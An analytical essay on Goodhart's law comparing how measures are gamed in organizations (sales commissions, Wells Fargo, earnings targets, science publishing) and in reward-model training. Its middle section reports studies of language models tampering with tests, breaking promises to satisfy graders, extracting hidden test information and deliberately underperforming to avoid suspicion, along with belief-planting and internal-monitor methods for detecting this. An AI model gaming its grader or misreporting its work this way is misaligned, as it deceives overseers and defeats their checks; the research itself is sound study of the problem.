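Firms that sell large software systems usually pay salespeople a commission rate that rises with their total sales for the period. Suppose the rate is 5% on the first million dollars in a quarter and 15% on everything above that. Two $1 million deals earn the salesperson $100,000 if they close in different quarters and $200,000 if they close in the same one. The salesperson can offer the second customer 20% off to sign in the first quarter and still make $170,000. The firm loses $200,000 of revenue and pays $70,000 more in commission.

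*The Cost of High-Powered Incentives* (Larkin, 2014) studied a leading software vendor with a scheme of this kind and found that salespeople agreed to significantly lower prices in quarters when closing a deal paid them better. According to Kwak's (2014) discussion of the research in *The Cost of Comp Plans*, it covered nearly 8,000 deals by 412 salespeople over seven years, with an average size of about $350,000 and an average discount above 30%. For each deal, Larkin calculated what the salesperson would have earned by closing it a quarter earlier or later, then estimated how much extra discount went with the more lucrative date. The mispricing cost the vendor 6 to 8% of its revenue.

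One reader of Kwak's article, with 25 years in the industry, objected that salespeople can't give discounts of that size alone. Executives trying to meet their own quarterly targets approve them, and customers have learned to wait for the end of the quarter. That is probably true, and it means executives share the blame. But pressure from executives affects the whole sales force at once, whereas Larkin linked the discounts to what each salesperson stood to gain from the timing of the deal. The approvals also show why concealment is a bad test of gaming. A salesperson who knows that a discount achieves nothing except a better commission is gaming the scheme, even if an executive approved it.

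A sales manager regulates the sales team but is also an agent of the firm, and may game a target of their own. *Do Agents Game Their Agents' Behavior?* (Benson, 2013) uses records from 244 firms to study sales managers who were just short of their own quotas. These managers have a private reason to keep weak salespeople and to lower those salespeople's quotas. Benson estimates that this reason accounts for 13 to 15% of quota adjustments and retentions among poor performers.

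A field experiment at 294 car dealerships gives stronger causal evidence. Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2020), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, randomly assigned dealerships to receive the same sales bonuses either in advance, to be repaid if they missed the target, or afterwards as usual. Behavioral economists had expected people to work harder to avoid a loss, but paying in advance lowered sales by 5%, or $45 million over four months. Pierce and colleagues attribute the drop to stronger incentives for gaming. Random assignment establishes that paying in advance reduced sales, but the gaming explanation rests on further analysis.

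### The accounts at Wells Fargo

Wells Fargo, one of the largest American banks, gave its branch staff targets for the number of products they sold to each customer. In September 2016 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a federal regulator, fined the bank $100 million. The bureau found that employees had opened about 1.5 million deposit accounts and submitted more than half a million credit card applications that customers may not have authorized. Some employees temporarily moved customers' money into the new accounts to make them look real, and some invented email addresses to enroll people in online banking. The bank had dismissed about 5,300 employees over these practices.

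In February 2020 the bank agreed to pay $3 billion to settle criminal and civil investigations by the Department of Justice and the Securities and Exchange Commission. According to the Department of Justice, the sales goals were unrealistic, the misconduct ran from 2002 to 2016, and senior managers of the branch network knew about it from the beginning. People within the bank already called the misconduct "gaming".

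The case clearly meets all the conditions, because an employee who forges a signature on an application knows that the customer doesn't want the account. The bank also reported the number of products per household to its investors as a sign of how well it served its customers, so a figure that branch staff had inflated to keep their jobs also misled the market. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, the staff's conduct is a normal cobra effect, in which the agent sets the measure directly.

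### Executives and the earnings target

For executives of listed companies, one target is the quarterly earnings that analysts expect. In *The economic implications of corporate financial reporting*, Graham, Harvey and Rajgopal (2005) surveyed 401 financial executives, most of them chief financial officers, and asked what their company might do if, near the end of a quarter, it looked likely to miss the target. The question covered only actions that accounting rules allow.

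| Action | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Cut spending on research, advertising or maintenance | 79.9% |
| Delay a new project, even at a small sacrifice in value | 55.3% |
| Book revenue now if the rules would allow either quarter | 40.4% |
| Offer customers incentives to buy this quarter | 39.1% |
| Draw down reserves | 27.9% |
| Postpone an accounting charge | 21.3% |
| Change accounting assumptions | 7.9% |

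Surprisingly, executives were far more willing to delay a good project, which alters the company itself, than to change an accounting assumption, which alters only the report. This may be because the Enron scandal had given accounting tricks a bad name. A regulator who polices only the books may therefore push executives toward a kind of gaming that costs companies more. A 2006 follow-up by the same researchers, *Value Destruction and Financial Reporting Decisions*, concluded that companies trying to meet earnings targets by legal means had destroyed more value than the famous frauds of the period.

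In a survey of executives, 78% said they would give up economic value to keep earnings smooth. The question was hypothetical, and only 10.4% of the people approached replied, but people who game their numbers might be expected to deny it. The executives said bonuses weren't the main reason. More than three quarters cited the outside reputation of management, and over 80% cited the stock price. One said, "I miss the target, I'm out of a job."

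It is harder to say whether this is intentional gaming than in the other cases. The executives know the difference between earnings and value, and they act to raise earnings. But many described the sacrifice of value as the lesser evil. Investors assume that any healthy company can find an extra cent or two of earnings when it needs to, so a company that misses its target looks as if it has something to hide. Suppose every company adds two cents to its quarterly earnings and investors, knowing this, subtract two cents. Investors are not deceived on average, but a company that stops adding looks two cents worse than it is. An executive who delays a project for that reason may believe, perhaps correctly, that a fall in the share price would hurt shareholders more than the delay.

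If the goal is shareholders' wealth, including next quarter's share price, that belief means the third condition is not met. If the goal is the long-run value of the business, the condition is met and the executive is gaming. People in firms disagree about which goal they are supposed to pursue, and the definition can't settle that. An executive who admits delaying the project to protect their own career is gaming under either goal.

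### Effort that follows the measure

Reallocation, which Koretz described in schools, can happen in any job where the employer measures only part of the work. The economists Bengt Holmstrom and Paul Milgrom built the standard model of this. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, take as one example a teacher who can spend effort on basic skills, which a test measures, or on higher-order thinking, which no test measures. The school pays a salary plus $\alpha$ for each point on the test. The best choice of $\alpha$ is

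$$\alpha = \frac{B_1 - B_2\,\dfrac{C_{12}}{C_{22}}}{1 + r\sigma^2\left(C_{11} - \dfrac{C_{12}^2}{C_{22}}\right)}$$

$B_1$ and $B_2$ are what the school gains from a little more effort on basic skills and on thinking. The $C$ terms describe how the teacher's personal cost of effort rises, and the ratio $C_{12}/C_{22}$ is how much effort the teacher takes away from thinking skills for each unit added to basic skills. The denominator accounts for risk, where $r$ is the teacher's risk aversion and $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the test. The formula assumes that teachers do some of the unmeasured work because they care about it.

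Suppose the test is perfectly accurate, so that the denominator is 1, and each unit of effort added to basic skills takes half a unit away from thinking. If both are worth 1 to the school, the best reward is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ per point. If thinking is worth 2, the best reward is zero. If it is worth 3, the school would do better to penalize high scores. The best reward falls even though the test has no error, because the test doesn't measure thinking.

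A stronger result follows when the worker doesn't mind how a given amount of effort is divided. Holmstrom and Milgrom's example is a builder remodeling a house, whose punctuality the owner can measure but whose care and courtesy the owner can't. With a flat fee, the builder will willingly work up to some point and divide the time as the owner asks. Any bonus for punctuality, however small, makes time spent on it pay better than time spent on care, so the builder puts all the effort into punctuality. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that a job done with no care is worth nothing, so the flat fee is best even if the builder doesn't mind risk. Where the tasks can be separated, they recommend giving the measurable ones to one person with strong incentives and the rest to another with weak ones.

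In a footnote they add that manipulation would weaken the best incentive in the same way as noise does. A simple version shows how. Let measured performance be real work $t$ plus faked work $m$, let real work cost the worker $t^2/2$ and faking cost $km^2/2$, and let each unit of real work be worth 1 to the employer. A worker who earns $\alpha$ per measured unit does $t = \alpha$ of real work and $m = \alpha/k$ of faking. The value created, less both costs, is

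$$\alpha - \frac{\alpha^2}{2}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k}\right)$$

which is largest at $\alpha = k/(k+1)$. If faking gets expensive four times as fast as working, so that $k = 4$, the best rate is 0.8 and a fifth of measured performance is fake. At $k = 1$ the best rate is 0.5 and half of it is fake. An employer who has thought the matter through will therefore still put up with some gaming, because an incentive weak enough to prevent it would also prevent the work. With honest but noisy measurement and no faking, the best rate in the same setting is $1/(1 + r\sigma^2)$, which is identical whenever $r\sigma^2 = 1/k$. For setting the bonus it makes no difference whether the number is unreliable because of chance or because of cheating.

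Whether somebody is gaming a measure depends on their intent, which is hardest to see when they shift effort from one task to another. Teaching basic skills does serve the goal, so whether a teacher who spends an hour on fractions instead of essays is gaming depends on what the teacher believes about that exchange. Jacob and Levitt could detect falsified answers from the answer sheets because altering answers leaves patterns that honest teaching rarely produces. Moving an hour from essays to fractions leaves no such trace, so an investigator has to ask the teacher why they did it.

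## Whether language models game their rewards on purpose

An investigator who suspects a teacher of gaming can ask the teacher about it. Reasoning models write out their reasons before they answer, even when no one asks for them, but researchers disagree about how much of the models' behavior those reasons explain. They also disagree about whether training gives a model any aim involving its reward.

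### What reinforcement learning strengthens

In the simplest form of reinforcement learning, a model with parameters $\theta$ writes an answer $y$ to a prompt $x$, a grader gives the answer a reward $r$, and the training algorithm adjusts the parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$$

Here $b$ is a typical reward and $\eta$ is a small step size. The gradient points in the direction that makes this answer more likely, so answers that score above $b$ become more common and answers that score below it become less common. The reward only sets the size and sign of the step. The model doesn't receive it as an input, and the formula works the same way whether or not the model knows that a grader exists.

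Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, argued in the well-known essay *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward just strengthens whatever computations led to it, whereas textbooks often describe a reinforcement learning agent as trying to get reward. Suppose someone presses a button to reinforce a robot each time it puts trash in a bin. The robot is probably processing information about trash and bins at that moment, so pressing the button strengthens those computations. The robot may later find out about the button, but training has given it no particular reason to press it.

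Turner argued that developers who select for high reward won't necessarily get agents that want reward, since evolution selected for passing on genes without producing people whose main aim is to pass on genes. Selection also can't separate things that always occur together. In a standard example, which *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) also uses, a game-playing agent got its reward for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level, and it learned to run to the right.

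A trait can even spread without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) analyzes this with the Price equation, which biologists use to describe changes in gene frequency. Suppose that a round of training multiplies the probability of each answer by a weight $w$ that averages 1. Let $z$ be 1 for answers that have some trait and 0 for the rest. The share of answers with the trait then changes by

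$$\mathbb{E}[wz] - \mathbb{E}[z] = \text{Cov}(w, z)$$

If a fifth of a model's answers end with an offer of further help, and those answers happen to be more accurate and get an average weight of 1.5, their share rises from 20% to 30% in one round, even though the offers did not affect the grades.

A policy can exploit a reward model's errors without having any representation of the reward model. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, training makes that kind more common.

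### Why a model might learn to aim at the grader

The main reply to Turner is that most tricks work on only one kind of task, whereas reasoning about what the grader rewards helps on nearly all of them. Suppose a developer trains a model on 10,000 answers spread evenly over $K$ kinds of task. Each kind has its own trick, which the model uses in 10% of answers of that kind. In 0.1% of all answers, the model instead reasons about what the grader rewards, and this scores just as well. Training then reinforces each trick $1{,}000/K$ times and the reasoning about the grader 10 times. With one kind of task, the trick is reinforced 100 times as often as the reasoning. With 100 kinds, they are reinforced equally often, and with 1,000 kinds, the reasoning is reinforced ten times as often as any single trick.

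This assumes that a strategy reinforced on one kind of task carries over to the others. *Physics of RL*, a blog post, studies the same question with a mathematical toy model and reaches a similar result. In this model, reward-seeking reasoning can start out very rare and still dominate after training if the training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at the start, the more diverse the training must be, and the boundary is roughly a straight line when both are plotted on logarithmic scales.

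Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues at four organizations, puts such arguments in measurable terms. Its framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, quantifies the training pressures that make a trait more common. It predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as reward-seeking. But an unthinking habit can spread for the same reasons as a plan, so the spread of a trait doesn't show that there is an intention behind it.

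A general strategy also wouldn't have to be about reward. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should find several similar motivations about as plausible, because training would favor them too.

Turner has since accepted part of the reply. In *2025-Era "Reward Hacking" Does Not Show that Reward Is the Optimization Target*, Turner drops one of the original arguments, that a system can't learn to pursue reward early in training because it doesn't yet know about reward. Language models have read about reward before reinforcement learning starts, so thoughts about it can occur early and get reinforced. Turner now considers reward optimization more likely than in 2022, but still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously. Turner argues that so-called reward hacking is almost always specification gaming, in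 which a model finds an unintended way to satisfy the task's tests. Turner also cites an experiment in which Anthropic tried to lead a Claude model, step by step, to modify its own reward function. The model did so in 8 of 33,000 trials.

But Turner's standard is stricter than the one for intentional gaming. Chicago teachers who altered answer sheets were gaming the test intentionally if they wanted higher scores and knew the changes taught the children nothing, even if they didn't value scores for their own sake. A model could likewise game its tests on purpose without being a reward optimizer in Turner's sense.

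### A selector, a drifting policy and a reasoning model

An agent games a measure intentionally if it can tell the measure from the goal, acts to raise the measure, and knows that the act doesn't serve the goal.

A best-of-$n$ selector fails this test almost entirely. It is a few lines of code that sort answers by score and mechanically pick the highest. It has no representation of a good answer apart from the score, so it can't detect that a high-scoring answer is bad.

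A best-of-n selector has no intentions, but it can make deliberate gaming common even when the language model rarely does it. Suppose that one answer in a thousand is a deliberate attempt by the model to flatter the grader, and that such an answer always outscores the honest ones. Picking the highest-scoring of 1,000 answers will then return a flattering one 63% of the time.

A policy that drifts toward long answers is harder to classify. A capable model can explain that padding doesn't improve an answer, so it can probably tell length from quality. But the drift doesn't depend on that knowledge. Training made longer answers more likely because they scored well, and the model may now write them for the same reason it writes grammatical English. Unless the model pads answers in order to score better, this is a learned habit, not intentional gaming. It resembles a teacher drilling exam formats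 because every colleague does.

A language model that pads its answers out of habit can produce the same answers as one that pads to please the grader, as long as the grader's preferences don't change. But if both models come to believe that the grader prefers short answers, the one trying to please the grader should stop padding and the other should continue.

The third case is a reasoning model whose behavior does change with its beliefs about the grader. Reasoning models are far more capable than the models that Gao and colleagues in 2022 judged too weak for adversarial strategies. A way to examine them was devised by Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behavior.

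### Changing what a model believes about its grader

The obvious experiment is to state the grader's preference in the prompt and see whether the model follows it. Capable models often recognize that this is a test. In one transcript that Højmark and colleagues reproduce, the model reasoned that it should side with the users because the graders would reward that.

They therefore changed the model's beliefs through further training. They generated thousands of blog posts, memos, news articles and other documents that treated a made-up fact as true, and trained the model to predict this text. The documents described only what various parties wanted or rewarded, and never showed an AI model acting on those preferences, because the trained model might then have imitated that behavior.

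Teaching one belief wasn't enough. If a model learns that the grader likes a certain coding style and starts to use it, it may have inferred that users like that style too. Højmark and colleagues saw models make inferences of this kind, so they always set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader $G$ prefers some feature $f$ and that the developer $D$ prefers its opposite, and another copy learned the reverse. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a shorter account by the same researchers, defines the measure as

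$$\text{grader gap} = \text{rate}_f(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - \text{rate}_f(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

where each rate is how often that copy's work shows the feature. A model that ignores both parties has a gap of 0, and one that always does what the grader wants has a gap of 100 percentage points. If the developer wins every time, the gap is −100.

They applied this to four versions of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, saved at successive stages of a training run that aimed at capabilities and included no safety training. The harmless features were coding style choices, such as single or double quotation marks, and the tests used 14 sets of coding tasks. The gap in the grader's favor grew over the run, whether the other party was users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The gap changed much less when neither party was the grader. The increase in the grader's favor was clear on two of the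 four main sets of tasks and mixed on the other two.

They then repeated the experiment, this time testing honesty. In one test, the model has to promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, then finds that it can't finish the task without it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise after learning each pair of beliefs.

| Version of o3 | Grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants finishing | Grader gap |
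|---|---|---|---|
| Early in the run | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in the run | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The belief that the grader rewards finishing changed the late version's behavior little, because it had broken its promise almost as often before it read any documents. The belief that the grader rewards honesty had a large effect, as one would expect if the model had already learned that coding graders reward finished tasks. In a second test, the model faced bad consequences unless it falsified regulatory reports, and the gap was again small early in the run and large late.

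These results are good evidence that the late model acts to satisfy the grader, because changing only its beliefs about who wants what changed its behavior. The style experiments are weaker evidence that it knows it is acting against the developers' wishes. In one transcript, the model recalled that the grader liked single quotation marks but didn't recall that the leadership wanted double ones, so it may not have noticed any conflict. The honesty experiment provides stronger evidence. In one transcript, the late model recalled that the leadership treats broken commitments as a serious failure, reasoned that the grader would run the tests, and decided to make the promise and break it, which it called "explicit deception" in its own reasoning. Højmark and colleagues chose their transcripts as illustrations, so these don't show how often the model reasons this way.

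To check the method, the researchers also applied it to models whose tendencies they already knew. They trained one copy of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, to please the user, another to please the grader and a third to please OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, the method correctly identified whom each copy was trained to please, but on the three other sets of tasks, the copy trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader. Redwood Research had separately trained two open models by rewarding them for passing coding tests, and both had learned to cheat by tampering with the tests. The cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had an average grader gap of 86 points on one style feature, compared with 33 for the original. In the other model, Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 to 15. The documents never mentioned the cheating methods, so the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b had probably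 learned something broader than one trick.

The o3 result comes from a single training run. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, a blogger writing as vigji (2026) tried to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of training, and found no effect. The null result is hard to interpret because Højmark and colleagues had to adjust their documents and training many times before the method worked reliably. Olmo's training may also have been shorter or less prone to produce the effect. *Tracing Eval Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* compares two models in the same family that differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning, and finds that the later one mentions roughly twice as often that it may be undergoing evaluation. The two findings don't conflict, because a model can notice a test without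 trying to please whoever grades it.

### Cheating that models disown

Højmark and colleagues had to create the conflict between grader and developer, but METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI systems can do, found such conflicts in its own tests. METR's *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) describes models from several developers getting impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the setup of the task. The models' reasoning and answers showed they were aware that users didn't want this, and they disavowed cheating strategies when METR asked about them.

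A model's disavowal of a shortcut when asked is better evidence of what it knows than of what it aims to do. The model can tell the score from the goal and knows that the shortcut doesn't serve the goal, but it may not use that knowledge while it is working. Similarly, a person who agrees that speeding is dangerous may still drive too fast without thinking about it. Checking whether a model follows explicit instructions is a better test, since the model has just read the prohibition. *Quickly Assessing Reward Hacking-like Behavior in LLMs*, a small test with four scenarios, found that o3 exploited the setup far more than four other models did, often after being told not to.

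More recent cases look more deliberate. Højmark and colleagues report that when METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in 2026, the model used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden set of tests. They also cite Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, which describes the model gaining unauthorized access to the correct answers for a task, then submitting a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". A teacher who corrects students' answer sheets but leaves a few wrong answers on each is doing the same thing. It is hard to explain the model's behavior without supposing that it distinguished its score from honest performance, wanted the score to pass inspection, and knew that it hadn't earned it.

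Some models cheat much more than others. Højmark and colleagues note that METR detected cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol at a higher rate than by any other public model it had evaluated with the same agent software. Newer models don't necessarily cheat more. In the four-scenario test, o3 exploited the setup most, followed by o1-preview, and Claude Opus 4 exploited it less than the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. How often a model cheats doesn't show whether it does so intentionally. A model with a habit of taking shortcuts could cheat in half its runs without considering the grader, and a model that recognizes a test for cheating has a reason to behave well during it.

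### Whether stated reasons are the real ones

Much of this evidence consists of what models write before they act, and that writing may not cause what they do. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* tests how much the final answer depends on the written reasoning in Qwen2.5 models. In its experiments, reinforcement learning that rewarded only correct answers made the models more accurate but didn't reliably make their answers depend more on the written reasoning. A model might therefore write about its grader and then do what it would have done anyway.

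A model's stated reasons can also be ambiguous. Turner points out that when a model writes that it should do something "to get higher reward", it may, for example, care about the reward or be using the word loosely to mean doing the task well.

The objection is weaker for difficult acts. METR's *June–August 2025 Progress Report* describes tests in which models received clues to the answer. When a model needed written reasoning to use a clue, an automated monitor could almost always detect this from the text. Planning how to get around tests unnoticed probably takes more reasoning than picking a style of quotation mark, so a written plan for a complicated exploit deserves more trust than a passing remark about graders.

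Højmark and colleagues designed their experiment to measure only what the model does under different beliefs, so it doesn't depend on the model's stated reasons. Researchers can also avoid relying on stated reasons by looking inside the model, and Højmark and colleagues report findings of this kind from Anthropic's documentation for two models. In Claude Opus 4.8, a monitor that reads the network's internal activity found signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, where neither the prompt nor the model's text mentioned grading. In Claude Fable 5, researchers suppressed the internal representation of the grader, which changed the model's behavior and lowered its training reward. This implies that the representation plays some part in producing the behavior, whatever the written reasoning contains, but it doesn't show that the model knew it was acting against its developers'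 wishes.

### Are planted beliefs too artificial?

The beliefs in the o3 experiments were false and sometimes silly, such as the belief that an OpenAI executive insists on double quotation marks. Further training can also change a model in unintended ways, and a set of documents might make one party more persuasive than another, so the absolute size of any gap is unreliable. These problems matter less when comparing early and late versions of the model, because both learned from the same documents. If the late version simply absorbed documents better, the gaps between users, leadership and the law should have grown as much as the gaps involving the grader, but they didn't.

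The method in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* may fail on later models if they learn to distrust what they read in training. A reader of the LessWrong post on the paper raised this possibility, and Højmark and colleagues share the worry. They found no clear sign of such distrust in their tests, but a model that suspects its beliefs were planted could hide its preferences, and the experiment would then not detect them.

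A commenter on Turner's post suggests a more charitable reading, that o3 wants to "solve the task" but its idea of the task is closer to what the grader checks than to what people mean. Such a model would treat the grader as the authority on success, like the new teacher who thinks that test scores and learning are the same thing, and it wouldn't be gaming anything. This reading is plausible for some style choices, but it fits the promise experiment badly. In that experiment, the model had been told in the documents that its developers wanted the opposite, and the transcript shows it weighing the two.

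### Whether "intention" is the right word

One could accept all these results and still deny that a model intends anything, treating talk of its aims as only a convenient way to predict its outputs. Højmark and colleagues define reward-seeking as representing the grader and letting beliefs about it guide behavior, and their experiment measures the influence of those beliefs through behavior alone. They also do not distinguish a model that values approval in itself from one that seeks approval to protect some other aim, such as avoiding modification.

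Whether an agent pursues a target for its own sake or for some further reason hardly matters for gaming, since most people who game a target do it for a further reason, like keeping a job. Jacob and Levitt inferred teachers' intentions from the way cheating varied with incentives, and the inference from o3's behavior has the same form. It is less secure because we know from experience what it is like to be a teacher under pressure, but we have no such knowledge about a language model. If intention requires conscious experience, these experiments give no evidence about it. But the definition of intentional gaming covers only what the agent can distinguish, what it acts for and what it knows, and researchers can test for all of those without settling whether a model has experiences.

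Whether a model games its rewards on purpose also affects how developers can correct it. If a model pads its answers out of habit, a developer can give long, empty answers low scores, which directly weaken the habit. This may not work on a model that pads because of its beliefs about the grader. Such a model may learn only that this grader checks for padding, and keep doing whatever it believes other graders reward.

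## Whether the dominant mechanisms differ between organizations and reward models

The evidence so far suggests that organizations go wrong mainly because people manipulate measures on purpose, while reward models go wrong mainly because optimization selects for their errors. The best-known examples fit this contrast, but both domains have examples of every type of mechanism, and the quality of the evidence varies widely.

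| Type | Organizations | Reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Regressional | Small schools won North Carolina's awards far more often than large ones. Strong evidence: Kane and Staiger expected this from chance alone and found it in four years of records. | Gold reward rose more slowly than proxy reward. Moderate: Gao and colleagues measured the gap, but inferred its cause from the curves. |
| Extremal | Star salespeople became weak managers. Weak: sales seem to have been a poor guide at every level, not only at the top. | Gold reward fell when optimization went too far. Strong for the fall, moderate for the cause. |
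| Causal | Texas reading scores rose more than twice as much on the state test as on the national one. Strong for the gap, moderate for coaching as its cause. | Rewarding length alone reproduced most of the apparent gains from a reward model. Strong for the role of length, moderate for the harm. |
| Adversarial | Chicago teachers altered answer sheets. Strong: suspect classes lost over half their reading gains on a guarded retest. | A late version of o3 broke promises to satisfy its grader. Moderate: the result comes from one training run. |

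The o3 example fits the last column only loosely, because its training run was meant to improve capabilities, and graders in that kind of training often run tests instead of predicting human preferences.

### Three forms and a culprit

The rows of this table overlap. Regressional, extremal and causal Goodhart are ways a proxy can diverge from a goal, and in adversarial Goodhart an agent causes the divergence. Manheim and Garrabrant acknowledge that agents can produce Goodhart effects "following any of the earlier paradigms". An agent can select cases that score well by luck, push a system into a region where the measure fails, or raise the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Garrabrant noted in *Goodhart Taxonomy* that extreme cases are a natural target for manipulation, because an adversary can control a few extreme cases more easily than all cases.

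Manheim and Garrabrant's example of a teacher who changes grades shows how hard it can be to tell causal from adversarial Goodhart. A footnote says the example is causal only if the teacher is the regulator. Suppose a teacher grades essays to find out which pupils need help, then raises a few grades to encourage the children. The teacher has spoiled their own measure, which is causal Goodhart. If the school also ranks teachers by these grades, and the teacher raises them to move up the ranking, this is adversarial Goodhart. In both cases, the grades are equally useless for finding out who needs help.

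Part of the contrast between the two domains therefore comes from the definitions. Organizations consist of people with their own aims, so much of what goes wrong there counts as adversarial, whatever form it takes. If a language model pads its answers, we call this causal if we think of training as the developers' tool, and adversarial if we think the model has its own aims.

Critics of the taxonomy have objected particularly to the adversarial and regressional types. One reader thought "adversarial" too broad to be useful, because it covers everything from a badly placed tax threshold to falsified company accounts. The same reader objected to the regressional type because selecting on noise isn't what Goodhart described. Without that type, selection on error in reward models would include only the extremal part, and the table would no longer include the small schools.

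In *Multiparty Dynamics and Failure Modes for Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence*, Manheim (2018) divides failures that involve several agents into five kinds, from accidental steering to direct hacking of another agent's goal, and traces them back to the regressional, extremal and causal types. On this view, involving another agent doesn't create a fourth way for a measure to fail, which partly answers the complaint about breadth.

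Mateusz's alternative scheme, in *Goodhart Typology via Structure, Function, and Randomness Distributions*, avoids the overlap. It sorts failures by whether the person intervening was wrong about which variables affect which, how strongly, or how much is random. It also separates beliefs that were wrong from the start, went out of date, or failed because of the intervention itself. Adversarial Goodhart then becomes a special case of a world that has changed since the person learned about it. But a cheating teacher and an honest change in the curriculum would count as the same kind of failure, so the scheme can't test a claim about deliberate manipulation.

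### Asking about form and finder separately

It is clearer to ask separately what form the divergence between proxy and goal takes in each case and how it was found. The divergence may be random error, a region where the old relationship fails, or a way to raise the proxy that bypasses the goal. It may be found through planning, when someone foresees that an act will raise the proxy and does it for that reason. It may be found through reinforcement or selection, when whatever scored well gets repeated, copied or kept, whether or not anyone understands why it scored well. It may also be found by chance, without any search.

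Manheim comes close to this distinction in writing that agents can "stumble into or intentionally exploit" the same failures. One of Manheim's toy models shows how a group can stumble into a failure. Suppose pushing a measure up helps until the total push reaches 10, then does harm. Four agents who each push by 3 would do no harm alone, but together they reach 12. No plan to pass 10, or reward for passing it, led them there.

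Altered answer sheets and padded answers both raise the score without advancing the goal, but people planned the first, while reinforcement produced the second. The small schools' awards and the winners of best-of-$n$ sampling are alike in both respects, at least when $n$ is small, because in each case a ranking picked out lucky scores. The claim that the dominant mechanisms differ between organizations and reward models is therefore two claims, one about how scores depart from the goal and one about the process that leads to the departure. The second looks more promising.

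Some cases don't fit this division neatly. *A few thoughts on using the Goodhart Taxonomy*, a blog post, considers a manager who treats agreement as a sign of good reasoning. People agree more with a boss, so the manager notices that standing up and speaking forcefully brings agreement, concludes that this is good communication, and does it more. The manager is sincere, but has learned to game the measure roughly as a language model learns to pad. The writer classified the effect of power on agreement first as adversarial, then causal, then regressional, then adversarial again. The case is easier to classify if we ask separately what form the gaming takes and how it was found, because the form is a bypass and the manager learned it through reinforcement.

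People can also deliberately game automated systems. Some electricity markets set prices with an optimization program whose criteria are known. Manheim recounts that the energy company Enron legally exploited this by timing maintenance to move prices in its favor.

Conversely, *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes language models that learn to exploit gaps in real-world regulations through reinforcement learning. Nobody tells them to look for gaps, but exploiting them earns more reward. A company's tax lawyers might find the same gap by reading the rules. The failure would take the same form, and a regulator who saw only the behavior might not be able to tell how the gap was found.

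Data on behavior often don't show whether people gamed a target deliberately. Medical Xpress (2023) reports on a study of English hospitals and their target of treating patients within 18 weeks. Hospitals close to the target seemed to act to meet it, while those further away apparently didn't try. The researchers suggested that hospitals may choose patients by the target instead of clinical need, but said they hadn't designed the study to investigate motives.

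### Poor methods that spread without cheating

Scientific publishing is a good test of the claim that gaming in organizations requires intent. Universities often judge researchers by how many papers they publish, as a proxy for how much they discover. Smaldino and McElreath (2016), in *The natural selection of bad science*, built a simulation in which this practice lowers the quality of research even though every scientist is honest.

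The simulation has 100 labs that test hypotheses, of which one in ten is true. A lab's power $W$ is the probability that it detects a true effect. Its effort $e$, between 1 and 100, is the care it takes to avoid false positives, and care takes time. At each time step, a lab starts a study with probability $h$. If the hypothesis is false, the study supports it anyway with probability $f$:

$$h = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e \qquad f = \frac{W}{1+(1-W)e}$$

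Journals publish every positive result on a new hypothesis and no negative ones, so a lab publishes $h(0.1W + 0.9f)$ new findings per step on average. With $W = 0.8$, this is $h(0.08 + 0.9f)$.

| Effort | Chance of starting a study | False-positive rate | Papers per step | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.63 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

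A lab with effort 15 publishes about two and a half times as many papers as one with effort 75. It even makes slightly more true discoveries, because it runs more studies, but readers have to find them among many more false ones.

After each step, the program removes one of the older labs and adds a copy of a lab with a high publication score, sometimes with a small random change in effort. No lab changes its own methods, yet effort falls steadily across the population. Smaldino and McElreath compare this to the evolution of giraffes, whose necks grew longer over generations because long-necked animals had more offspring, not because individuals stretched their necks.

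They then tried to stop the decline by having labs replicate published studies. A lab whose finding failed to replicate lost 100 times what a paper was worth. Even when half of all studies were replications, effort still fell to the minimum, though more slowly. Under such penalties, careful labs could do better than careless ones on average. But the best records belonged to careless labs that had not been caught, and the best records decided whose methods spread. As in the small-schools problem, choosing the top of a ranking selects for luck.

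In *Replication of the natural selection of bad science*, Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues (2023) describe how Kohrt rebuilt the simulation from its written description before looking at the original code. Most results matched, but one differed because a coding error in the original had kept each lab's own replication rate from affecting its behavior. In the corrected version, labs turned almost entirely to replications for a while because these were always publishable, but they did them carelessly and effort still collapsed.

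In this simulation, the measure fails partly through a bypass, because careless methods produce papers without producing knowledge, and partly through random error. Selection among labs favors both, much as reinforcement learning does when it selects among answers. The simulation therefore shows that an organization's measures can go bad without anyone scheming.

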